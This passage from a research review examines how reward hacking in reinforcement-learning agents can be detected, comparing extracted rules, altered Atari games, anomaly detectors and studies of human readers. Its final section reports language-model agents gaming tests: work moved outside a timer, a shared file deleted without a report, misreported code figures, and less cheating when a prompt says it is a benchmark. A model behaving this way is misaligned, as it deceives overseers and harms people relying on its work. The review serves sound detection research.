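| DistShift | Followed the wall | Between a shortcut and goal misgeneralization | Move the goal |
| Cart-pole reward | Paid for the pole's angle alone | Shortcut in the reward | Start at the edge of the track |
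| Breakout reward | Paid for missing bricks | Shortcut in the reward | Start with bricks missing |
| BeamRider reward | Treated a hit as a bad sign | Reward hacking | Watch a trained agent |
| Car reward | Paid for staying in a corridor | Reward hacking | Watch a trained agent |
| Lunar lander reward | Paid for low height at any speed | Reward hacking | Watch a trained agent |

The Pong agent's strategy is a shortcut because the agent still tries to return the ball but uses a bad cue. The faults in the learned rewards also began as shortcuts, since each reward model relied on something that was only correlated with success. They led to reward hacking when an agent got a high score from the reward model by failing the task.

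The paper presents DistShift as goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in the new layouts, which looks more like a loss of skill. So none of the nine cases is a clear example of goal misgeneralization.

### Whether the rules were necessary

For Kangaroo and Seaquest, the manual and a few minutes of recorded play would have been enough to expose the wrong strategies, because the manual states the aim and the recording shows the agent doing something else. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this as a general way to find loopholes, in which one observes undesirable behaviour and then checks whether the reward encourages it. It suggests that designers who adjust rewards by trial and error probably catch the most blatant loopholes this way.

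A recording of normal play would not have exposed the wrong strategies in Pong and DistShift. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks like one that follows the ball, and an agent that follows the wall reaches the goal like any other. The researchers could have found both faults without rules, by changing the opponent in Pong and moving the goal in DistShift, but there were many things they could have changed, and the rules gave them a specific idea to test.

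The cart-pole and Breakout rewards are the best evidence for reading the rules. Both produced agents that did well in ordinary episodes, so anyone watching them would have been reassured. Reading the trees also revealed the problem before any agent was trained. But these trees were the reward models themselves and were not extracted from an existing network, so the results do not show that extraction would preserve such a fault.

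None of these cases shows a tree extracted from a network revealing a reward hack that someone watching a recording would have missed. This is partly because the tasks are games with visible aims. A readable rule could be more useful for a policy that controls a power grid or a wind farm, which may be much harder to judge by watching, but none of these studies demonstrates this.

Evidence from larger training environments also supports watching what agents do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that many types of flaw in its environments were first found in recorded runs, not in code review. This evidence is indirect, because the reviewers were reading environment code rather than rules extracted from a policy, but it shows that people can miss an exploit in readable code that an agent then finds.

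### Related successes and missing failures

Reading can also help once someone knows where to look. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five developers of a strategy-game agent examined its planning. The agent used a learned model of the game to look several moves ahead, so the developers read predicted futures rather than extracted rules. They used sudden drops in the agent's estimated chance of winning to choose which decisions to inspect. At one of these decisions, the model wrongly predicted that a base's health would increase.

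*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also starts from known faults. It searches for episodes in which an agent fails, then trains decision trees to distinguish those episodes from normal ones. The trees were highly accurate, and their paths describe the conditions under which the agent tends to fail. To use this method on reward hacking, someone would first have to recognise some episodes as hacks.

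Kalra and Brown are unusual in reporting a case where reading the rules failed. They tested reward trees on grids of handwritten digits, where each digit is the reward for visiting its square. For the digits 0 to 3, they used a tree with three tests, which was easy to interpret and picked out recognisable strokes. For the digits 0 to 9, they used a tree with four levels of tests. Agents trained on this tree did almost as well as those trained on a neural reward model, but the researchers found it hard to tell exactly how the tree sorted the digits.

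Failures like this are probably more common than the literature suggests, because a fault that someone finds and repairs makes a better case study than a tree that nobody could interpret. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine games and describe wrong strategies that the trees revealed in two of them. The other trees may reflect sound strategies or contain faults that nobody noticed. To find out, researchers would need to test readers on agents with known faults and on sound agents, and count the missed faults and false alarms.

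## Tests that change the environment or watch behaviour instead

An auditor can also look for reward hacking without examining the network's internals. They can change the environment and see whether the agent still copes, as researchers did when they froze the opponent in Pong, or they can record the agent's behaviour and check it for signs of hacking. Neither method needs a decision tree or named features, so rule extraction is worth using only if it reveals problems that these methods miss, or reveals them sooner.

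### Altering a game through its memory

Atari games come without source code, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes them by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, one group of memory cells holds the cars' colours and another controls their movement. Writing the same number into every movement cell makes the cars drive side by side.

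Pong was harder to alter. Two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, and the game ignores changes to one of them. To hold the opponent still after its shot, the program repeatedly writes the opponent's old position into the other cell while the ball is heading for the agent. It determines the ball's direction by comparing the ball's position with its position one step earlier.

A lower score in an altered game might only mean that the game is harder. The researchers therefore trained new agents on the altered versions and asked at least three people to play both versions. The agents in the table below learned with PPO, the algorithm also used for SYMPOL's trees.

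| Alteration | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

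In Pong and MsPacman, new agents did about as well on the altered version as the old agents had on the original. The altered games were playable, so the old agents' drop in performance came from what they had learned. The Boxing result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because people also did worse with one arm.

The agents in the Kangaroo row may punch monkeys because punching earns points, or because they never discover that climbing earns more. Even agents trained on the altered version, which has no monkeys to punch, scored nothing. That suggests poor exploration, at least within the fairly short training these agents received.

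### Seventeen games and 128 people

In 2025, researchers used HackAtari to test about a dozen types of agent on 17 games, making one to four changes to each game. They chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had trained only on the original games and played 30 episodes of each version. The console repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so a fixed list of moves, like the ones that sufficed for the pruned Moore machines, would not work reliably.

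The researchers also recruited 160 people and kept the results of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested this way. The exceptions were MsPacman with a new maze and BankHeist with two police cars.

The next table gives scores before and after six of the changes. The second column gives scores for a PPO network that receives the screen image, and the third for a PPO network that receives a list of the objects' positions and types. The fourth is for a SCoBots agent, which also receives precomputed relations between objects.

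| Change | Screen | Object list | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite: ice floes moved | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
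| Kangaroo: no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Most agents could not cross a road where every car had stopped. People averaged over 12,000 points in Seaquest with nothing to shoot, so players can score in other ways, but the agents had not learned how.

To compare types of agent, one can subtract the score of random play from each result and calculate how much of the agent's lead was lost. Averaged over the middle half of the 15 games that people also played, the published scores give these approximate losses:

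| What the agent receives | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| The screen (five networks) | 75–95% |
| Simplified images showing only the objects (four networks) | 45–75% |
| A list of objects | 60% |
| Objects and their relations (SCoBots) | 20% |

SCoBots lost the least, but this figure overstates their robustness. They scored 21 in the original Breakout, where the PPO network that sees the screen scored 391, and zero in the original Kangaroo, so their score there could not fall. Recolouring the player also made no difference to them, because they work from object positions. Where the alteration changed the task itself, SCoBots sometimes failed almost completely, losing about 97% of their lead in Frostbite and all of it in Seaquest.

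The SCoBots' good result in Pong is odd, because the original SCoBots followed the opponent's paddle and failed when it was hidden. This test presumably used one of the corrected versions. The network with the plain object list got the worst score in the altered Pong, so named inputs don't prevent shortcuts. They only let people find shortcuts by reading the policy, which wasn't necessary to find the failures in this experiment.

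The comparison with people is uneven. People played the altered game last, after half an hour of practice, and could adapt while playing, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. The human scores are good evidence that most of the altered games were no harder than the originals, but they don't show that people would have coped without a chance to adapt.

### Who decides what to alter

Delfosse and colleagues argue that importance maps can't establish that a policy uses a shortcut like the one in Pong, and that environment variations are "necessary". They are right that a test has to change something, because when two cues always agree in the record, as with the cart's lamp and range sensor, almost any explanation will fit, including an extracted rule.

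But an auditor has to think of the change before testing it. Altering every pair of Seaquest's 172 features, for example, would take 14,706 tests. If a tree's path to a suspicious action uses three features, the auditor can start with those three. The Pong tree helped in this way.

An auditor with no hypothesis can make random changes instead. HackAtari, for example, includes a script that swaps colours at random. A random change can show that an agent is fragile, but the auditor still has to work out why. The agent could be relying on a bad cue, or its network may never have seen a red boxer. A tree is also an incomplete guide to what to change, because it can only use features that somebody included in its inputs.

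These tests have a further problem with reward hacking, because they look for a drop in the score, and the score is the proxy. Suppose an auditor takes the truck away from the first cart, the one that shuttles under the scanner. A cart that delivered parcels would have nowhere to put them and would soon stop earning points, but the shuttling cart would score exactly as before. The warning sign here is a score that doesn't fall when the goal is removed, so an auditor who looked only for drops would pass the cart as robust.

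### Sudden changes and anomaly detection

Other researchers have tried to recognise hacking from behaviour alone, usually starting from a 2022 study of nine misspecified proxy rewards. The study varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, how long they trained, how finely they could control their actions, and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

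In some cases, once the agent passed a certain level of capability, it abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. A small network might deliver parcels properly while a slightly larger one learns to exploit the scanner. A clean audit of the small network, with or without rules, would then be very weak evidence about the larger one.

Because such jumps are hard to predict from earlier agents, the researchers proposed anomaly detection, which means judging from a policy's behaviour whether it is aberrant, and offered several simple detectors as baselines. Any such detector needs a standard of normal behaviour, for instance a policy that people already trust. For the cart, that could be the human driver. The main advantage is that the detector needs no information about the scanner, but it would also flag a cart that had found a better route to the truck,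 just as AlphaGo's Move 37 would have looked anomalous.

### Six detectors and their labels

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a larger system and measured its errors. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three tasks designed to provoke hacking. Six detectors examine each episode:

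- The first compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its usual value.
- The second looks for strange patterns in the reward, such as sudden jumps.
- The third checks whether proxy and true reward have stopped moving together over the last 50 steps.
- The fourth learns which sequences of three actions are common and flags episodes full of rare ones.
- The fifth flags scores far outside the normal range.
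- The last monitors the reward code for tampering.

The first and third need the true reward. A panel of five experts had to agree on that reward for each environment, which took three rounds of ratings.

Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes, and judged 21.3% of them to be hacks. On this set, the combined system caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged really were hacks. The paper doesn't state a false-alarm rate, but these figures imply one:

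- hacks: 0.213 × 2,156 ≈ 459
- hacks caught: 0.817 × 459 ≈ 375
- episodes flagged: 375 / 0.784 ≈ 478
- false alarms: 478 − 375 = 103, or about 6% of the 1,697 normal episodes

With a false-alarm rate of 6%, most alarms would be false if hacks were rare. If only 1% of episodes were hacks, then 10,000 episodes would contain 100 of them. The system would catch about 82 and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. An auditor could raise the threshold, but Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising precision to 85–90% on their own data would reduce the share of hacks caught to 65–70%.

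The researchers could not afford to have experts label the remaining 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as a hack if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Measuring the detectors' accuracy against these labels would be circular, so the researchers sensibly report it only for the expert-labelled set. However, their claims about how often hacking occurs across all the episodes rely partly on the detectors' labels.

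The experts' labels are also broader than reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. One category, "objective misalignment", includes a navigation agent that takes an inefficient path, which may just be a poor navigator. For the simulated robots, the true objective was energy efficiency, so a half-cheetah that runs fast but wastes energy could count as hacking, even though the usual task is only to run. The 81.7% therefore partly measures how well the detectors reproduce this particular idea of what the designers wanted.

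For a comparison closer to pure anomaly detection, the researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct normal episodes and flagged any episodes it reconstructed badly. This method caught 67.1% of the hacks and, by the same arithmetic, raised false alarms on about 7% of normal episodes.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Hacks nobody thought of | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
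| Rule extraction | The network's actions in many states, and named features | Possible, if the tree keeps the exploit and the reader recognises it | Rate unknown | A person's time to read |
| Altered environment | Control of the environment | Only if a change happens to expose them | Rate unknown | Inventing and building each change |
| Detectors with a true objective | Recorded episodes and a measure of the objective | Possible, if they lower that measure | About 6% of normal episodes | Agreeing on the objective and measuring it |
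| Anomaly detection | Examples of normal behaviour | Possible, if they look unusual | About 7% in one test | Finding examples to trust |

The automatic detectors add little computing time. Shihab and colleagues' system added about 4%, and it detected hacking about 12 episodes after the hacking began. Detectors for language models can be more expensive and less accurate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes it as impractical to have a leading model judge every run. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

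For the first cart, counting parcels is still the simplest check. If somebody can measure what the designer wants, even on a small sample of episodes, there seems to be little reason to begin with a tree.

Rules are more useful once a detector has flagged an episode and the auditor has to find the cause. A rule such as "if position is above 11, reverse" shows where in the aisle things go wrong. Rules can also apply to situations that haven't happened yet, whereas a detector can judge only recorded episodes. For example, an auditor can check what a tree would do if the truck parked at the south door, then run the network there to see if it does the same. A reader may also notice harm that the chosen objective doesn't count, such as the route over the box of glassware, provided the tree has kept that route.

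How often these advantages appear in practice is unknown. No published study seems to have run rule extraction and a behavioural detector on the same hacked agents. The work on SCoBots comes closest, but it used altered games to confirm a suspicion that came from the tree, so it did not compare the two methods. Shihab and colleagues extracted no rules. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same recordings of honest agents and agents with known exploits, some common and some confined to rare states. The rare exploits would be the most informative, because an unweighted tree tends to drop them and a detector that scores whole episodes may barely register them.

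## Studies of people reading extracted policies

Reading a policy exposes a reward hack only if the reader notices it. Researchers have tested how well people can follow a model by hand and how much they trust it. They have also tested whether explanations help people notice faults, but on ordinary prediction models, not extracted policies. People follow small decision trees fairly well but may still miss a fault in one.

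### Following a model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested simulatability on 1,000 people online. Each person received three small models: a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a neural network with three hidden units, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. A worksheet split the calculations for the regression and the network into simple arithmetic.

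Participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. Then, without a fresh worksheet, they had to say what the answer would be if one number in the input changed. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried properly.

| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
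| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If everyone who couldn't follow a model guessed, only about 54% of people followed the tree on the first question, and about 20% followed the network. The models were simple, with at most five inputs.

People's accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations grew. Slack and colleagues count about three operations per test, so a path with ten tests takes 32 operations and one with 15 takes 47. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that readers may struggle beyond about 100 operations. A person could therefore probably follow a single decision in one of the drones' trees, even though each tree has about 1,800 tests.

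An auditor, however, has to read every path. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that trees, rule lists and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable. People can keep only so much in mind, so a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact network. Slack and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because none of the trees they showed people needed as many operations as the largest networks. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, with 4,879 rules, is a good example of the problem Lipton describes.

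Earlier studies give mixed evidence on how a model's size and form affect people's ability to understand and use it. Slack and colleagues report that Lage and colleagues ran six studies, each with 150 people, on sets of if-then rules. People took longer to use more complex rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. Allahyari and Lavesson found that people considered decision trees more understandable than rule-based models, but their study measured only people's impressions.

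All of these models give one answer per input. To understand a policy, a reader also has to work out how each action affects the next state, as in the example of the first cart looping under the scanner.

### Tracing a tree whose features have no names

In the ReShap study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree extracted from a MsPacman agent and asked them to work out the tree's action in four situations. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. The evidence is weak because they tested only one kind of model and present the results as charts, without stating average accuracy, time or trust in the text.

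The questions also don't fit the printed tree. Each question gives values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The tree first compares feature 13 with a threshold of 0.81, so nobody could apply even the first test. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree.

Even perfect answers would be little evidence that readers could detect a hack, because the features in ReShap's Atari trees have no names. As Lipton points out, a model is readable part by part only if its inputs are interpretable.

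Qian and colleagues also extracted a tree for Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities. One of its paths fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a certain speed and not rotating too fast in one direction. A reader can see that this slows a fast descent. It would have been a better tree to show people, but the study used only MsPacman.

The printed trees are cut to three levels of tests for legibility, but the reported fidelity and return are for the full trees. A reader of the short version could miss an exploit further down and would not learn of it from the published scores.

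ReShap's scores also show that higher fidelity doesn't guarantee a higher return. In Lunar Lander, a tree agreed with one network in 78% of states and a logistic regression agreed in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the network's return while the regression earned 198%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure. The regression's high return should also make an auditor wary, because a copy that earns nearly twice as much as the network is clearly behaving differently from it.

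In each of the two Atari games, one agent had learned to take the same action in every recorded state. Its tree was a single leaf, which anyone could read correctly at a glance. The researchers treat these trees as uninformative because any copy matches such an agent. An auditor would find them very informative, but could learn the same thing by counting the agent's actions.

### What ratings of Pong programs can show

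*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a user study of INTERPRETER in which 19 machine learning practitioners compared four Pong policies: a set of polynomial formulas, a long list of rules from SCoBots, nine weighted logic rules from NUDGE, and INTERPRETER's Python program. They rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, how well they could follow the choice of action, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. The Python program came first and NUDGE second.

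The top-rated program contains a check on the opponent's height that the researchers describe as misaligned and later remove. They did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. The study was close to a test of detection, since the program was short, its features had names, and the form explained that the agent should return the ball. The other three policies also use the opponent's position, so the researchers could have asked about all four.

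The instructions told participants "You do not have to carefully read them", which would have made detection less likely. The ratings therefore mostly reflect how readable each format looks. They are useful for choosing a notation, but a program can look clear and still contain a bad rule.

The trust question is particularly hard to interpret. Participants rated whether they could check that the agent "selects the correct action for the correct reasons", on a scale from "I do not trust" to "I fully trust". Someone who found the program's test on the opponent could reasonably give a high score because the program had made checking possible, or a low score because the agent's reason was wrong. A high average could also mean that most participants had missed the fault.

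### Noticing a fault that nobody mentioned

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its errors. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 people models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People predicted a model's output best when its workings were visible and it had few inputs. But those who could see the workings were less able to notice and correct a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information. Auditors may have the same problem, although people looking for a fault may read more critically than people using a model's predictions.

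In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to the auditor's task by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. They marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the mark, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the classifier's answer switched to the marked class. They called a classifier faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time.

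They then showed 200 people a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested three kinds of explanation and included a group that saw none. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the image. A concept test measured how strongly the classifier's answer depended on a concept that a person had specified. A ranking listed the training images that had influenced the answer most. The table gives the median ratings.

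| Explanation | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty classifier with any of the explanations. Saliency maps and concept tests lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Among warned participants, only those with the concept test rejected it. That test can reveal a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

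The saliency maps could also cause false alarms. In separate measurements, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the tag even when the classifier did not use it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It scores the explanation methods themselves, so a good score may mean that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but a person could still overlook it.

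Trees have an advantage over the explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested. If a tree contains the rule "if the lamp is lit, stop", the reader sees the lamp without having to suspect it first. The image results may therefore be too pessimistic for short trees with well-chosen features. The lamp must still be among the tree's inputs, and the reader must realise that it is a bad cue. A reward hack may also involve no suspicious feature. The first cart's rules, for example, use only its position, which any delivery cart would need.

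### Rules that make a bad model look trustworthy

Faithful rules can reassure people about a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) studied this with law students and a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 students which of 37 features such a model should use. Everyone objected to race and gender, and the most popular features were previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

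The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the popular features. The model was a set of rules, so they could show it to some students directly. The others saw one of three sets of rules that imitated it. The 41 students, about ten for each version, each said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
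|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the popular features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the popular features | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small, but the difference was very large. It appeared even though the researchers had warned students that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender.

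Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when misleading rules must exist. Suppose a reader accepts rules that disagree with the model in at most a share *t* of cases. Rules without the forbidden features will pass if

*d* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*.

Here *d* is the disagreement between the model and the best rules of any kind, and *r* is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden features. The extra disagreement with that substitute when the rules must also avoid those features is *a*. If *d* and *r* are each 1% and *a* is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so a reader who tolerates 4% would accept the misleading rules. The essential condition is that *r* is small, which means that other features can stand in for the forbidden ones, as the cart's range sensor can for the lamp.

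The researchers chose the features to mislead readers, as in the work on rule lists that hide unfairness, but an honest auditor could produce the same effect by leaving the lamp out of the symbolic state. Readers might then trust the cart more because the rule uses the sensor they expected. The bail study was also easier than many audits because the students already knew which features should not appear, whereas someone auditing a policy may have no such list.

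Interaction seems to help. Of six other students who could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of each race, only one trusted it. An auditor could likewise ask for separate rules for a lit and an unlit lamp, but only if the record contains both cases and the auditor thinks to ask about the lamp.

### Language models as readers

A language model could read far more rules than a person can, and several projects already use one to explain policies. INSIGHT, the method that produced the polynomial formulas in the Pong study, has a language model describe those formulas in ordinary words. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that such descriptions are more likely to come from the model's prior knowledge of the game than from the formulas. The paper raises the same concern about SCoBots.

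This would be a serious problem for detecting reward hacking. Without reading the policy, a language model can state that Pong players should follow the ball and that the kangaroo should rescue the joey. If its explanation describes how people normally play instead of what the policy does, it will leave out the behaviour the auditor needs to find.

Qian and colleagues had a language model explain one decision of their MsPacman tree. They suggest using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. Their prompt asked the model to translate the numbers into a reason that makes sense in the game. The model answered that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This was accurate but gave readers no information beyond what the tree already showed, because the features have no names. Naming them would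 allow a better explanation but would also reveal the game to the model.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed in 2024 that language models could assess how interpretable a programmatic policy is. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* recommends also checking whether the models can explain a policy accurately without relying on prior knowledge. Its own Pong programs would suit this check, because the original and edited versions differ only in whether one test uses the opponent's vertical position or the ball's. A model that describes both programs as simply following the ball is probably relying on what it already knows about Pong rather than on the code.

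### Readers and planted hacks

None of these studies asked people or language models to find a planted reward hack in an extracted policy. Researchers could combine Adebayo and colleagues' method of planting faults with trees extracted from agents that exploit their rewards. They would first need to check that each tree still contained the exploit, because extraction can remove it.

Group size would also matter. If ten readers all missed a hack, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, compared with about 3% if 100 readers all missed it. To test whether the rules helped, a second group could watch recordings of the same agents for the same length of time.

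## Rule extraction and language-model agents

Researchers have extracted trees, programs and state machines from agents that play games, drive simulated cars and manage power grids. Many agents that companies now deploy are language models that write code and run commands, and these also hack their rewards. No published study seems to have extracted a decision tree from such an agent and found a reward hack in the tree. The closest existing methods turn an agent's transcripts into a state machine, infer the reward it was trained on, or describe its behaviour in short sentences.

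### Why the usual recipe stalls

Methods such as VIPER need three things that a language-model agent lacks: a short list of named features, a small set of actions, and a state that includes everything the policy responds to.

A language-model agent's input is text, and nobody can list in advance which properties of the text will matter. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to speed up training code while a timer measured one function call. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so the timed call only had to look up the answer. A decision tree could express this exploit only if its inputs included a feature such as "work done outside the timer", and anyone who had thought of that feature would probably have fixed the timer.

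The number of possible actions is also a problem. The power-grid network chose among 219 actions, but a language model writes its actions in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token commands. Exact matching also fails as a measure of fidelity, because it treats `ls -la` and `ls -al` as different actions even though they do the same thing. Measuring how similar the text is would not solve this, since `rm -r ./tmp` and `rm -r /tmp` differ by one character but delete different folders.

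Finally, the agent's next step can depend on anything earlier in the transcript, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Two runs rarely reach the same state, so recorded runs contain few repeated situations from which to fit a rule.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) warn in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that a model may omit or disguise the relevant reasoning in this text. An auditor therefore still has to check the text against what the agent does before accepting it as an explanation.

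### How often the newest models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes reward-hacking rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

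| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which says that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

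These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

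A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In one environment built to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that rules fitted to test transcripts could describe only how the model behaves in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

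Readers who skim transcripts can miss cheating. When peralice skimmed the runs that the benchmark had flagged as cheating, the flags looked like grading errors. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did.

### A state machine from 20 transcripts

The closest method to ordinary rule extraction comes from Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*. They call the lack of named features the "vocabulary gap" and have a language model fill it:

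1. Run the agent 20 times on the same task, and record every command and its output.
2. Ask a language model to propose categories for the commands and outputs.
3. Ask it to merge categories that mean the same thing.
4. Replace each step in the record with a pair of categories, such as "checks permissions" and "finds an exploitable permission".
5. Arrange the simplified runs in a tree, merge the points from which runs continue in similar ways, and count how often each step follows another.

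The result is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each arrow. The merging in step 5 lets the chain represent some of the agent's memory, because the algorithm can keep two states for the same pair of categories when the behaviour that follows depends on what came before.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to an agent attacking 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. On one of them, a misconfigured permission let a low-privilege user run any command as the administrator without a password. The chain shows that after discovering this, the agent took control immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first. It also shows that the agent often wrote a malformed command after looking up information about users. A single transcript would not show how common either behavior is.

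To test whether the chains contained useful knowledge, the researchers turned them into hints for a much smaller language model. Without hints, the model took control in three of 60 attempts. Hints based on the chain's most common path led to one success, and the best of the four kinds of hint led to 17. This is good evidence that the chains contain some knowledge of how to do the task, but it does not measure how closely they match the original agent.

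ATLAS is almost rule extraction in the strict sense. The chain is a readable model fitted to a network's behaviour, but it predicts categories of commands instead of specific commands, and it mixes the agent's choices with the computer's responses. The faults that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe are inefficiencies, and they were not looking for reward hacks.

An auditor using ATLAS to look for hacks would depend on the language model's categories. If the model put "edit the program" and "edit the tests" into one category called "edit a file", an agent that passed its tests by rewriting them would look like one that had repaired the program. Twenty runs may also be too few to catch a rare hack. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's test, 20 runs will contain no cheating about 85% of the time.

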